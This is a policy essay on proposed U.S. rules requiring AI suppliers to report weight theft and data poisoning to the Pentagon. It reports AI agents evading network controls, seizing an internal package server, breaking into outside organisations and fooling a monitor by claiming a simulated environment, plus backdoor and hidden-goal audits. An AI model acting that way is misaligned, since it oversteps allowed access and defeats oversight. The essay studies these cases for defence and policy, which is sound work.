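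Blocking outbound traffic can fail if any permitted service has a flaw. In July, OpenAI's network controls stopped one of its agents from reaching the internet directly. The agent then reached it through Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran so agents could install software packages without going online.

Response time matters as much as the speed limit. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied the one-terabyte model twice.

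Monitoring employees is harder because they have good reasons to open confidential files. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, pasted material into a notes program on a company laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. According to the indictment, Google found the uploads only after learning in late December 2023 that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. It then searched its own records of Ding's network activity, which showed uploads going back about 19 months.

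### Searching for poison

If an attacker plants poisoned text in public sources, none of these alarms will go off, because the attacker never breaks into the company's systems or takes anything from them. The company has to find the poison in the data or notice its effects in the model.

Good records of where data came from make both jobs easier. For each document, a company can store the address, the time of capture and a hash of the contents. These records can't show that a page is malicious, but once someone finds one planted page, the company can use them to find and remove everything else from the same site. The record must identify the contents, not just the name. On July 9, one of OpenAI's agents tricked Artifactory into storing an agent-controlled software image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any program used the substitute, but a program that checked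 only the name would have accepted it.

Ordinary quality filters are a weak defence, so a company might also search its training data for a rare phrase that appears on many unrelated pages and is always followed by similar text. This could catch careless attackers, but it would also flag many cookie notices and software licences, and it would miss attacks whose trigger never appears in the data.

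Companies do notice some unwanted changes during training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing it write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. The cause was flawed training tasks, not an attacker. Staff could see this problem in the model's everyday output, but a backdoor wouldn't show up there.

Scanners for hidden triggers have improved. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described one that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests whether any fragment produces the unusual effects inside the model that triggers do. They reported a low false-alarm rate on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner works best on backdoors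 that always produce the same output, and it needs access to the weights, so customers who can only send queries can't use it.

The best detection figures have come from inspecting a model's internal activity, under favourable conditions. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of backdoored models. When they compared a case where the model was about to misbehave with a normal one, the classifier scored the first higher more than 99 percent of the time. They trained it without information about the trigger, but their test inputs included it, so a company using this method would get no warning unless someone entered the trigger.

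Blind tests are closer to the real problem. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The Pentagon is in much the same position with most of its suppliers' models. In a similar exercise published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025, auditors couldn't reliably identify models trained to hide their abilities. A January 2026 study by Anthropic found that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, which is easier to detect than a backdoor.

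A scanner can also score high in these tests and still raise many false alarms. Given pairs of one poisoned and one clean image, the Dutch scanner for poisoned military images picked out the poisoned one about 94 percent of the time. If the scores of poisoned and clean images both follow bell curves of the same width, a setting that catches 95 percent of poisoned images would also flag about 29 percent of clean ones. A setting that flags only 1 percent of clean images would catch only about 45 percent of poisoned ones.

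### A hundred alarms for five poisoned sources

Even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because poisoned sources are rare. Suppose a company trains on data from 10,000 sources, five of which are poisoned. Its scanner catches 95 percent of poisoned sources and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones.

true alarms = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

false alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95

The scanner raises about 105 alarms, and fewer than five of them (under 5 percent) are real. It also has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95^5) of missing at least one of the five poisoned sources, which would stay in the training data unreported.

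A second scanner with the same error rates could cut the 100 false alarms to about one while keeping 4.5 of the real ones, but only if the two scanners' errors are independent. Scanners that look for similar things tend to misclassify the same sources.

Defining discovery would be awkward under Clause D of S. 4656, which has no materiality threshold and so wouldn't let the company set aside trivial cases. If every alarm counted as a discovery, the company would send the Pentagon about 105 reports within 72 hours, roughly 100 of them about clean data. If only confirmed poisoning counted, the company would first have to investigate all 105 sources, which would take five investigators about a month at one working day per source.

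A compromise would be to give companies a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to investigate alarms, and to treat any alarm they haven't ruled out by then as a discovered incident. Staff might dismiss alarms too hastily in order to meet the deadline. They can make this mistake even without a legal deadline. Anthropic reported that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer.

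Anthropic has also published an example of a large-scale search for rare events. After its models broke into outside companies' systems during hacking tests, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of what its models had done. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Many of these did show internet access, so they weren't all errors. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which were too many for people to read, and found the four incidents the company already knew about but no others as serious. Those four incidents involved seven test runs, or one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts.

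Automated reviewers can miss incidents too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, which persuaded the monitor. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour, but Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what to test for.

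### How long discovery takes

In the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, intruders had been inside for a median of 11 days before the victim found out, which is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model at 10 megabits per second. The median was 10 days when the victim's own staff discovered the break-in and 26 when an outsider, such as the police, told them. It was five days when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom, but a spy who has stolen weights has no reason to announce the theft.

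Spies can stay hidden for much longer. In September 2025 Google described an espionage campaign it linked to China, in which the intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. This was often longer than the victims kept their logs, so investigators couldn't tell how the intruders had got in. A company in that position could report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it and still not know what had been taken.

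Several AI companies' models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and the companies' own accounts give unusually precise dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
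| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September 9 |

According to the companies, these incidents were not weight thefts. OpenAI listed credentials, private code, datasets and some internal data among what its models had taken. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents.

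OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a search for open network connections. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7. The agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that its incident response leaders hadn't understood the message board's significance.

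Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Most of it took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

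If a 72-hour reporting rule had covered these events, the deadline would have depended on what counted as "discovery". If the clock had started with the discovery on July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23, ten days after the break-in ended. If it had started on July 5, when OpenAI confirmed that its own systems were compromised, the report would have been due on July 8, more than two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before that break-in.

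Anthropic began reviewing its 141,006 test runs on July 23, only after OpenAI's disclosure. It identified three incidents the next day and notified the victims on July 27. Anthropic said the two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything, although Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation group.

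A spy would probably be harder to catch than these models. The companies had detailed records of everything the models did, and Anthropic said that Claude never tried to hide the evidence. But the companies weren't watching these tests closely, and they presumably watch their weights more carefully. The cases suggest that records can go unread for months, but they are weaker evidence that a weight theft would take as long to find.

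Less serious incidents can take just as long to become public. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic published its account of this and similar cases 83 days later, on October 9, after notifying the government agencies involved and briefing the White House. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

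## The argument for mandatory reports to a defence department, premise by premise

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to publish their accounts of these incidents and what to leave out. The argument for taking that choice away from companies that supply the military has five premises:

1. Weight theft and data poisoning can damage national security.
2. The Defense Department would not reliably learn of them otherwise.
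3. Early notice lets the department do something that the company cannot.
4. A defence agency should be among those who receive the reports.
5. The gains exceed the costs.

The conclusion needs all five.

### Theft and poisoning can damage national security

Senator Banks bases the October bill on this premise. He told Vincent that stronger reporting would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand gives broader reasons for the June bill. In her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026), she argues mainly that humans must make the most critical military decisions, and incident reporting comes last in the list of what the bill would do.

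A reporting rule needs only a realistic chance of serious harm, and the experiments on vehicle detectors and coding agents are enough to show one, even though no public case links a stolen or poisoned model to a failed military operation and an enemy can often download a good substitute. The experiments don't show that every theft matters, so the premise supports a narrower duty than the one in S. 4656, limited to models the military uses or will probably use soon.

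### The department would not reliably learn of them otherwise

Outsiders can see very little of what happens inside an AI company. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent test failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Thallam suggests that Congress could plausibly set up incident reporting in response. This argument works even for readers who doubt the companies' claims about how dangerous their models are.

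The best evidence on whether contractors tell the Pentagon about security failures is *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It examines the reports that contractors filed from 2015 to 2021, mostly under the 72-hour DFARS clause or voluntarily. Some of what GAO found counts against the premise. Contractors sent 4,371 voluntary reports, nearly three times the roughly 1,500 mandatory ones. Companies cleared for classified work must also promptly report any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage, even on unclassified systems, so a cleared AI supplier that suspected a foreign spy of copying its weights would probably have to tell the department already.

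Neither fact is conclusive. The voluntary reports were about activity too minor for the mandatory rule, and a company risks little by passing on a suspicious email but more by admitting that it lost its best model. The espionage rule applies only if a company suspects espionage, and the company may not know for weeks who took its weights.

As a large customer, the department could also insist on a reporting duty in its contracts without waiting for Congress. But unless a statute required reporting, officials could drop the term in exchange for a lower price or earlier access to a model, and the companies they most want to buy from would be in the best position to refuse it.

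It is harder to tell whether a legal duty would make companies report. GAO sampled the mandatory reports and estimated how complete and prompt they were.

| Mandatory contractor reports, 2015–2021 | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Arrived more than 4 days after discovery | 51% |
| Arrived more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
| Did not know whether the attack had succeeded | 55% |
| Did not know whether it affected protected defence information | 21% |
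| Gave no clear answer on which military programmes it involved | 20% |
| Led to a follow-up report | 11% |

About half the reports were late, and most of them left out whether the intruder had got in. The total includes only the incidents that contractors reported, about 20 a month from an industry of many thousands of companies. That seems low, although nobody knows how many incidents there were.

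Contractors did not report every infection from SolarWinds, the operation in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. Officials at the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which receives the reports, told GAO that several contractors had found the malware on their systems but hadn't reported it, because they hadn't seen it run or seen any data leave. Other companies counted an incident as discovered only after an internal review had confirmed it, which delayed their reports by weeks. DC3 couldn't enforce the deadline because the contracting officer for each contract had that power.

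The record supports a modest version of the premise. A duty to report doesn't guarantee that reports arrive on time, and a new duty for AI would probably have the same problem with the meaning of "discovery". But even if a report arrives three weeks late, the department learns something it might otherwise never have heard.

GAO made six recommendations and had closed four as implemented by September 2025. DC3's representative now briefs officials from Cyber Command and other agencies on the mandatory reports twice a week. On late and incomplete reports, GAO credited the department with briefing contractors since May 2023 on the importance of reporting and with offering some of them free security services. GAO gave no new figures, so it isn't clear whether contractors now report sooner or more fully. The two recommendations still open concern the department's own incident database and its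 guidance on critical incidents. The department had expected to finish work on both in June 2025.

### Early notice lets the department do something the company cannot

A company that discovers a theft can lock out the intruder, and one that discovers poisoning can retrain the model. Telling the Pentagon within three days serves a practical purpose only if the department can do more than this, and it has four further options.

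The department can withdraw the model or test it again. The supplier can repair a model but often can't tell which military decisions relied on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the Anthropic dispute, records that Anthropic can't directly see how the department uses Claude, or even the risk scores that the government version assigns to users' prompts. Only the department could go back through the affected work. Withdrawal is slow, though. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, 2026, and more than six months later about a tenth of the company's classified workloads still had to be moved.

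The department can warn other suppliers. An intruder who got into one AI company through a flaw in shared software will probably try the same flaw elsewhere. Companies could also warn each other directly. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a bill that would protect AI developers from antitrust claims when they share information in good faith about threats such as model theft and distillation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Google and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) also support the bill.

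Sharing between companies would be faster than going through a government office, and it may be better for technical details. But it would be voluntary, and a company may not want its rivals to know that its weights were stolen. The department could pass on the warning without naming the victim, and add what its intelligence agencies know about the attacker.

A defence department that receives a report can start a counterintelligence inquiry. A company can search its own logs and interview its staff, but it can't get a warrant for an employee's home or find out what a foreign agency has been saying about the stolen files. Reporting quickly helps because logs expire and suspects leave the country.

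Finally, the military can change its tactics. If an enemy has the weights of a drone's vehicle detector, the company can't take the copy back, and a better detector may take months. But the military can fly the drone at a different height or add an infrared camera the same week. This is the clearest example of a response only the military can make, and it requires very little information.

| Use of a report | What the department must know | Would a three-day report be enough? |
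|---|---|---|
| Change tactics | Which model the thief has | Usually |
| Test the model again | Which version, and what kind of tampering | Partly |
| Open an inquiry | Which accounts and dates look suspicious | Enough to start |
| Warn other suppliers | How the intruder got in, or what text the attacker planted | Often not |

DC3 officials told GAO that they generally value complete information over quick information, with exceptions such as an incident that stops a contractor from supporting the military. Another exception would be when an enemy is rehearsing against an army's sensors.

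### One report and many

The uses above need only one report. An analyst with many reports can also look for a campaign, meaning a series of attacks by the same group. Missing reports are a bigger problem for this use, because linking attacks takes more than one report.

Suppose a foreign agency uses the same method against eight suppliers, and each has the same independent chance, p, of noticing and reporting it. Then

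P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)^8

P(at least two reports) = 1 − (1 − p)^8 − 8p(1 − p)^7

| Chance that each supplier reports | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 50% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |

If half the suppliers that notice something don't report it, the department's chance of receiving any report of the attack falls by about a third. Its chance of having two reports to compare falls by more than 60 percent. The SolarWinds attack was hard to recognise from a single report, because malware that did nothing visible at one contractor looked trivial until somebody knew that others had it too.

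Searching for campaigns therefore requires reports of failed attempts and minor oddities in a consistent format. A delay of a few weeks may not matter much. Changing tactics requires quick news of the few serious thefts. A single 72-hour rule serves neither purpose very well. A short deadline for confirmed thefts and a monthly summary of lesser events would suit both purposes and give suppliers fewer urgent reports to file.

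Even if all of this is true, GAO's findings give some reason to doubt that the department would use the reports. The department recorded more than 12,000 incidents on its own networks from 2015 to 2021. GAO picked out 30 that involved possible enemy or otherwise abnormal activity. Each should have led to a special report to inform commanders, but staff had written a report for only one of the 30. Of the proposals in Congress, only the House draft would require a response. Without such a rule, this premise describes only what the department could do.

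### A defence agency should be among the recipients

Several other agencies have a reasonable claim to these reports.

| Recipient | What it could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Re-test its own systems, change tactics, draw on military intelligence | It is also the supplier's customer |
| Commerce Department | Compare incidents across the industry, improve standards, adjust export controls | It has no say in how the military uses a model |
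| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Warn hospitals, power companies and other civilian users | It can't prosecute a thief or change military plans |
| FBI | Investigate a thief or an insider in the United States | It may hold back details to protect a case |

Congress hasn't settled on one agency. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a broad draft AI law that would send reports of critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the news site PYMNTS. Senator Young's bill would instead put the NSA, part of the Defense Department, in charge of identifying weaknesses specific to advanced AI. Young wants the NSA's intelligence professionals to have "the tools and direction needed to safeguard U.S. innovation", PYMNTS reported.

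The best argument against a separate report to the military is that one civilian office could receive every report and forward what the military needs. A frontier model has far more civilian users than military ones, and a supplier might speak more freely to an agency that doesn't buy from it.

However, forwarding is unreliable. The Pentagon pays specialist teams to monitor some contractors' connections to its network. GAO found that these teams didn't tell DC3 or the department's counterintelligence agency when they detected an incident at a contractor, and that DC3 officials hadn't known the teams' reports existed. Since this happened within one department, reports sent from one department to another could easily get lost too.

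That finding is also a reason not to assume that a report to "the Pentagon" reaches the right people there. DC3's *Report a Cyber Incident* describes the centre as the focal point and repository for contractors' cyber incident reports. Yet S. 4656 does not list DC3, the counterintelligence agency or the FBI as recipients. The Secretary could add them, but as written the bill would send a report of a suspected theft to six offices without guaranteeing that a counterintelligence investigator saw it.

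The weaker version of the premise holds. The military needs a copy of the report quickly because only it can protect its own operations, but it doesn't have to be the only recipient or the first. A single form sent to DC3, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency at the same time would avoid the forwarding problem, and the company would have to write it only once.

### The gains exceed the costs

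The most obvious drawback is duplication. GAO has counted seven incident reporting services among the methods that 14 federal agencies use to share information about cyber threats. The U.S. Senate text of S. 4656 would leave all of a company's other reporting duties in place. A company whose model was stolen could have to report to U.S. federal, EU and New York State authorities in the same week, and the work would probably fall to the few engineers trying to work out what the thief took.

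A 2023 alert from the law firm Wiley, *GAO Calls for Better Info-Sharing by ONCD and CISA After Cyberattacks*, suggested that a push for more information sharing may be inconsistent with new reporting mandates. Companies that share information informally do so to help, and may become more guarded once lawyers have to check every message. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce favours voluntary sharing. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asked Congress to move the expiry of a law that supports the sharing of cyber threat information from December 2026 to 2035.

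Over-reporting could waste more work than duplication. Suppose each report takes the company and the department 200 hours of work combined. If one report in 20 leads to something useful, each useful report takes 4,000 hours, or about two people's work for a year. If companies also report every malicious web page in their training data, and only one report in 1,000 helps, that rises to 200,000 hours, or about 100 people's work for a year. A clear threshold for reporting would avoid nearly all of that work.

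The reports themselves would also attract thieves. A foreign agency that stole them could learn which suppliers had weaknesses, which weaknesses they hadn't fixed yet and how much investigators knew. The department can't assume that its own systems are safe, since, according to GAO, hackers in 2019 breached the network of the agency that runs its information technology. DC3 puts the mandatory reports on a secret-level network where everyone with a relevant job can read them, which helps with warnings but gives an insider more to steal. Thieves would gain less if first reports named the model and the kind of incident but the company kept the technical details until the flaw was fixed. S. 4656 leaves such precautions to procedures that the Secretary would write.

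### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Cases like Linwei Ding's give a basis for the concern Banks raised on Fox about Chinese nationals at American AI companies, but nationality is a very poor test for espionage. If one in 1,000 Chinese nationals at these companies were a spy, a rule that treated them all as suspects would be wrong 999 times for each time it was right. It would also miss employees of other nationalities who took bribes.

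A 72-hour deadline makes this worse, because early evidence may show which account was used but not who used it. An engineer whose stolen password was used to access the model weights looks guilty at first. A report naming the engineer as a suspected foreign agent would reach several offices before anyone had checked the suspicion. Even after the full investigation of Ding, a judge threw out the espionage counts.

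AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad, and some would leave, or never come, if any unusual login could put their names in a Pentagon file. The rule can reduce this risk by requiring companies to report what an account did but withhold its owner's identity until investigators have evidence about that person. Representative Jackson's amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) takes a less strict approach to the same problem. It would give the department 180 days to publish voluntary guidance on espionage and other risks involving staff, and a year to assess those risks.

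### The fear that a report will be used against the supplier

The law firm Wiley's alert on the House draft, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, warned that companies may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if broad rules make anything wrong with them reportable. Contractors' lawyers have an interest in saying so, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives other suppliers a reason to agree.

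The dispute was over contract terms, not an incident report. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it, even on unrelated work. The department then issued two formal designations under separate laws.

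Two courts have reached different conclusions about the designations. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could tamper with models after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. The judge accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but ruled that it couldn't impose such sweeping penalties for criticism.

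On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found that the department had sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a national security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

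The judges' remarks at the hearing may be the most important part of the dispute for incident reporting. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of them suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with the department's distrust of a supplier, was enough to justify the label. S. 4656 would require a supplier to report deceptive behaviour and unauthorised actions by its models. Each report would be written evidence of unpredictability, and an official who already distrusted the supplier could add it to the company's file.

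The choice of recipient makes this worry more concrete. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who would receive reports under S. 4656, negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo explaining the government's reasons for the designation. The contracting officer, who has a say in whether the supplier keeps its contract, would also receive a copy.

TechNet, SIIA and two other trade associations made a related argument in court in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The associations represent companies that use Claude in products they sell to the government, so they had money at stake. Their warning was a prediction, and other AI companies signed agreements for classified work with the Pentagon within months of the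 designation.

There is also no direct evidence that fear keeps contractors from reporting. Under a long-standing rule that accompanies the DFARS clause, a report alone doesn't prove inadequate security, yet half the reports were late. DC3 officials attributed the delays to missing information and unclear definitions. Fear may matter more for AI, where a handful of suppliers depend on a few very large contracts.

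### Why silence can pay

A simple calculation shows how fear and secrecy work together. Let R be what a company expects to lose if the department learns of a theft, for example through lost contracts. Let q be the chance that the department finds out without the company's help, and P the extra penalty for having hidden it. A company that thinks only about money will report if

R < q × (R + P)

which is the same as

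P > R × (1 − q) ÷ q

If the department has a 50 percent chance of finding out without a report, a penalty slightly larger than R is enough. If the chance is only 10 percent, the penalty has to be more than nine times R. When thefts are harder for the department to discover by itself, it needs reports more, but a dishonest supplier also has less to fear from staying silent.

The department is unlikely to impose a penalty that large on a supplier it depends on, so reducing R is more practical. The U.S. Senate text of S. 4656 preserves existing legal privileges but contains no promise that officials won't punish a company for reporting. The House draft includes that promise, though an official might get around it by also citing a lack of trust.

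Complete immunity would go too far. A department that learns its supplier has had the same model stolen three times must be free to buy from someone else, and one of the main reasons for wanting the report is to be able to withdraw a faulty model. A better rule would let officials act on the facts of an incident but not on the company's decision to disclose it, and would give the company notice and a chance to respond before any penalty that affected its other business. The report would also go first to an office that doesn't negotiate with the supplier, which could be DC3, and that office would pass on the operational details.

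With a threshold and those protections, the benefits of mandatory reports probably outweigh the drawbacks for thefts of models that the military uses. There should be few such reports, since companies rarely lose their weights, and one timely warning could be very valuable. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured the benefits or the drawbacks.

### Whether the case is as strong for poisoning

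Poisoning can do more direct harm than theft, because it makes the model that the military relies on faulty. But most of the other premises are weaker for poisoning than for theft.

A duty to report adds little when the company is also unaware of the incident. Text planted on public websites to poison training data doesn't trigger the alerts that might reveal a theft, and the department might notice the poisoning first if a model behaves strangely in use. A legal duty could also discourage suppliers from checking their training data, because those that check will find suspicious pages and have to report them. Suppliers have less reason to avoid looking for theft, because they want to know whether a rival has their weights.

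A report of data poisoning is very useful to other developers because several of them train on the same public web archives, so planted text that one finds may be in the others' data too. Searching for a known phrase is routine. If one supplier reported 300 planted pages with the same hidden instruction, the others could search for it the same day. A theft report can warn other companies about an intruder's methods, but they can't use it to find a specific fault in their own models.

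The civilian cybersecurity agency or a network of companies could provide that benefit just as well by circulating the planted text, since poison in public data threatens a hospital's model as much as the army's. The Defense Department has a stronger claim to the report when someone tampers with data made for a military system, such as an army's own photographs of tanks. It can then re-test every system that used the data and ask who had access.

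Over-reporting is also a much bigger risk for poisoning than for theft. The argument therefore supports a mandatory 72-hour report for poisoning only when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect intent and the affected data has gone into a model that the military uses. For planted pages that a filter caught, a shared list that any developer could search would do more good than a report to the Pentagon.
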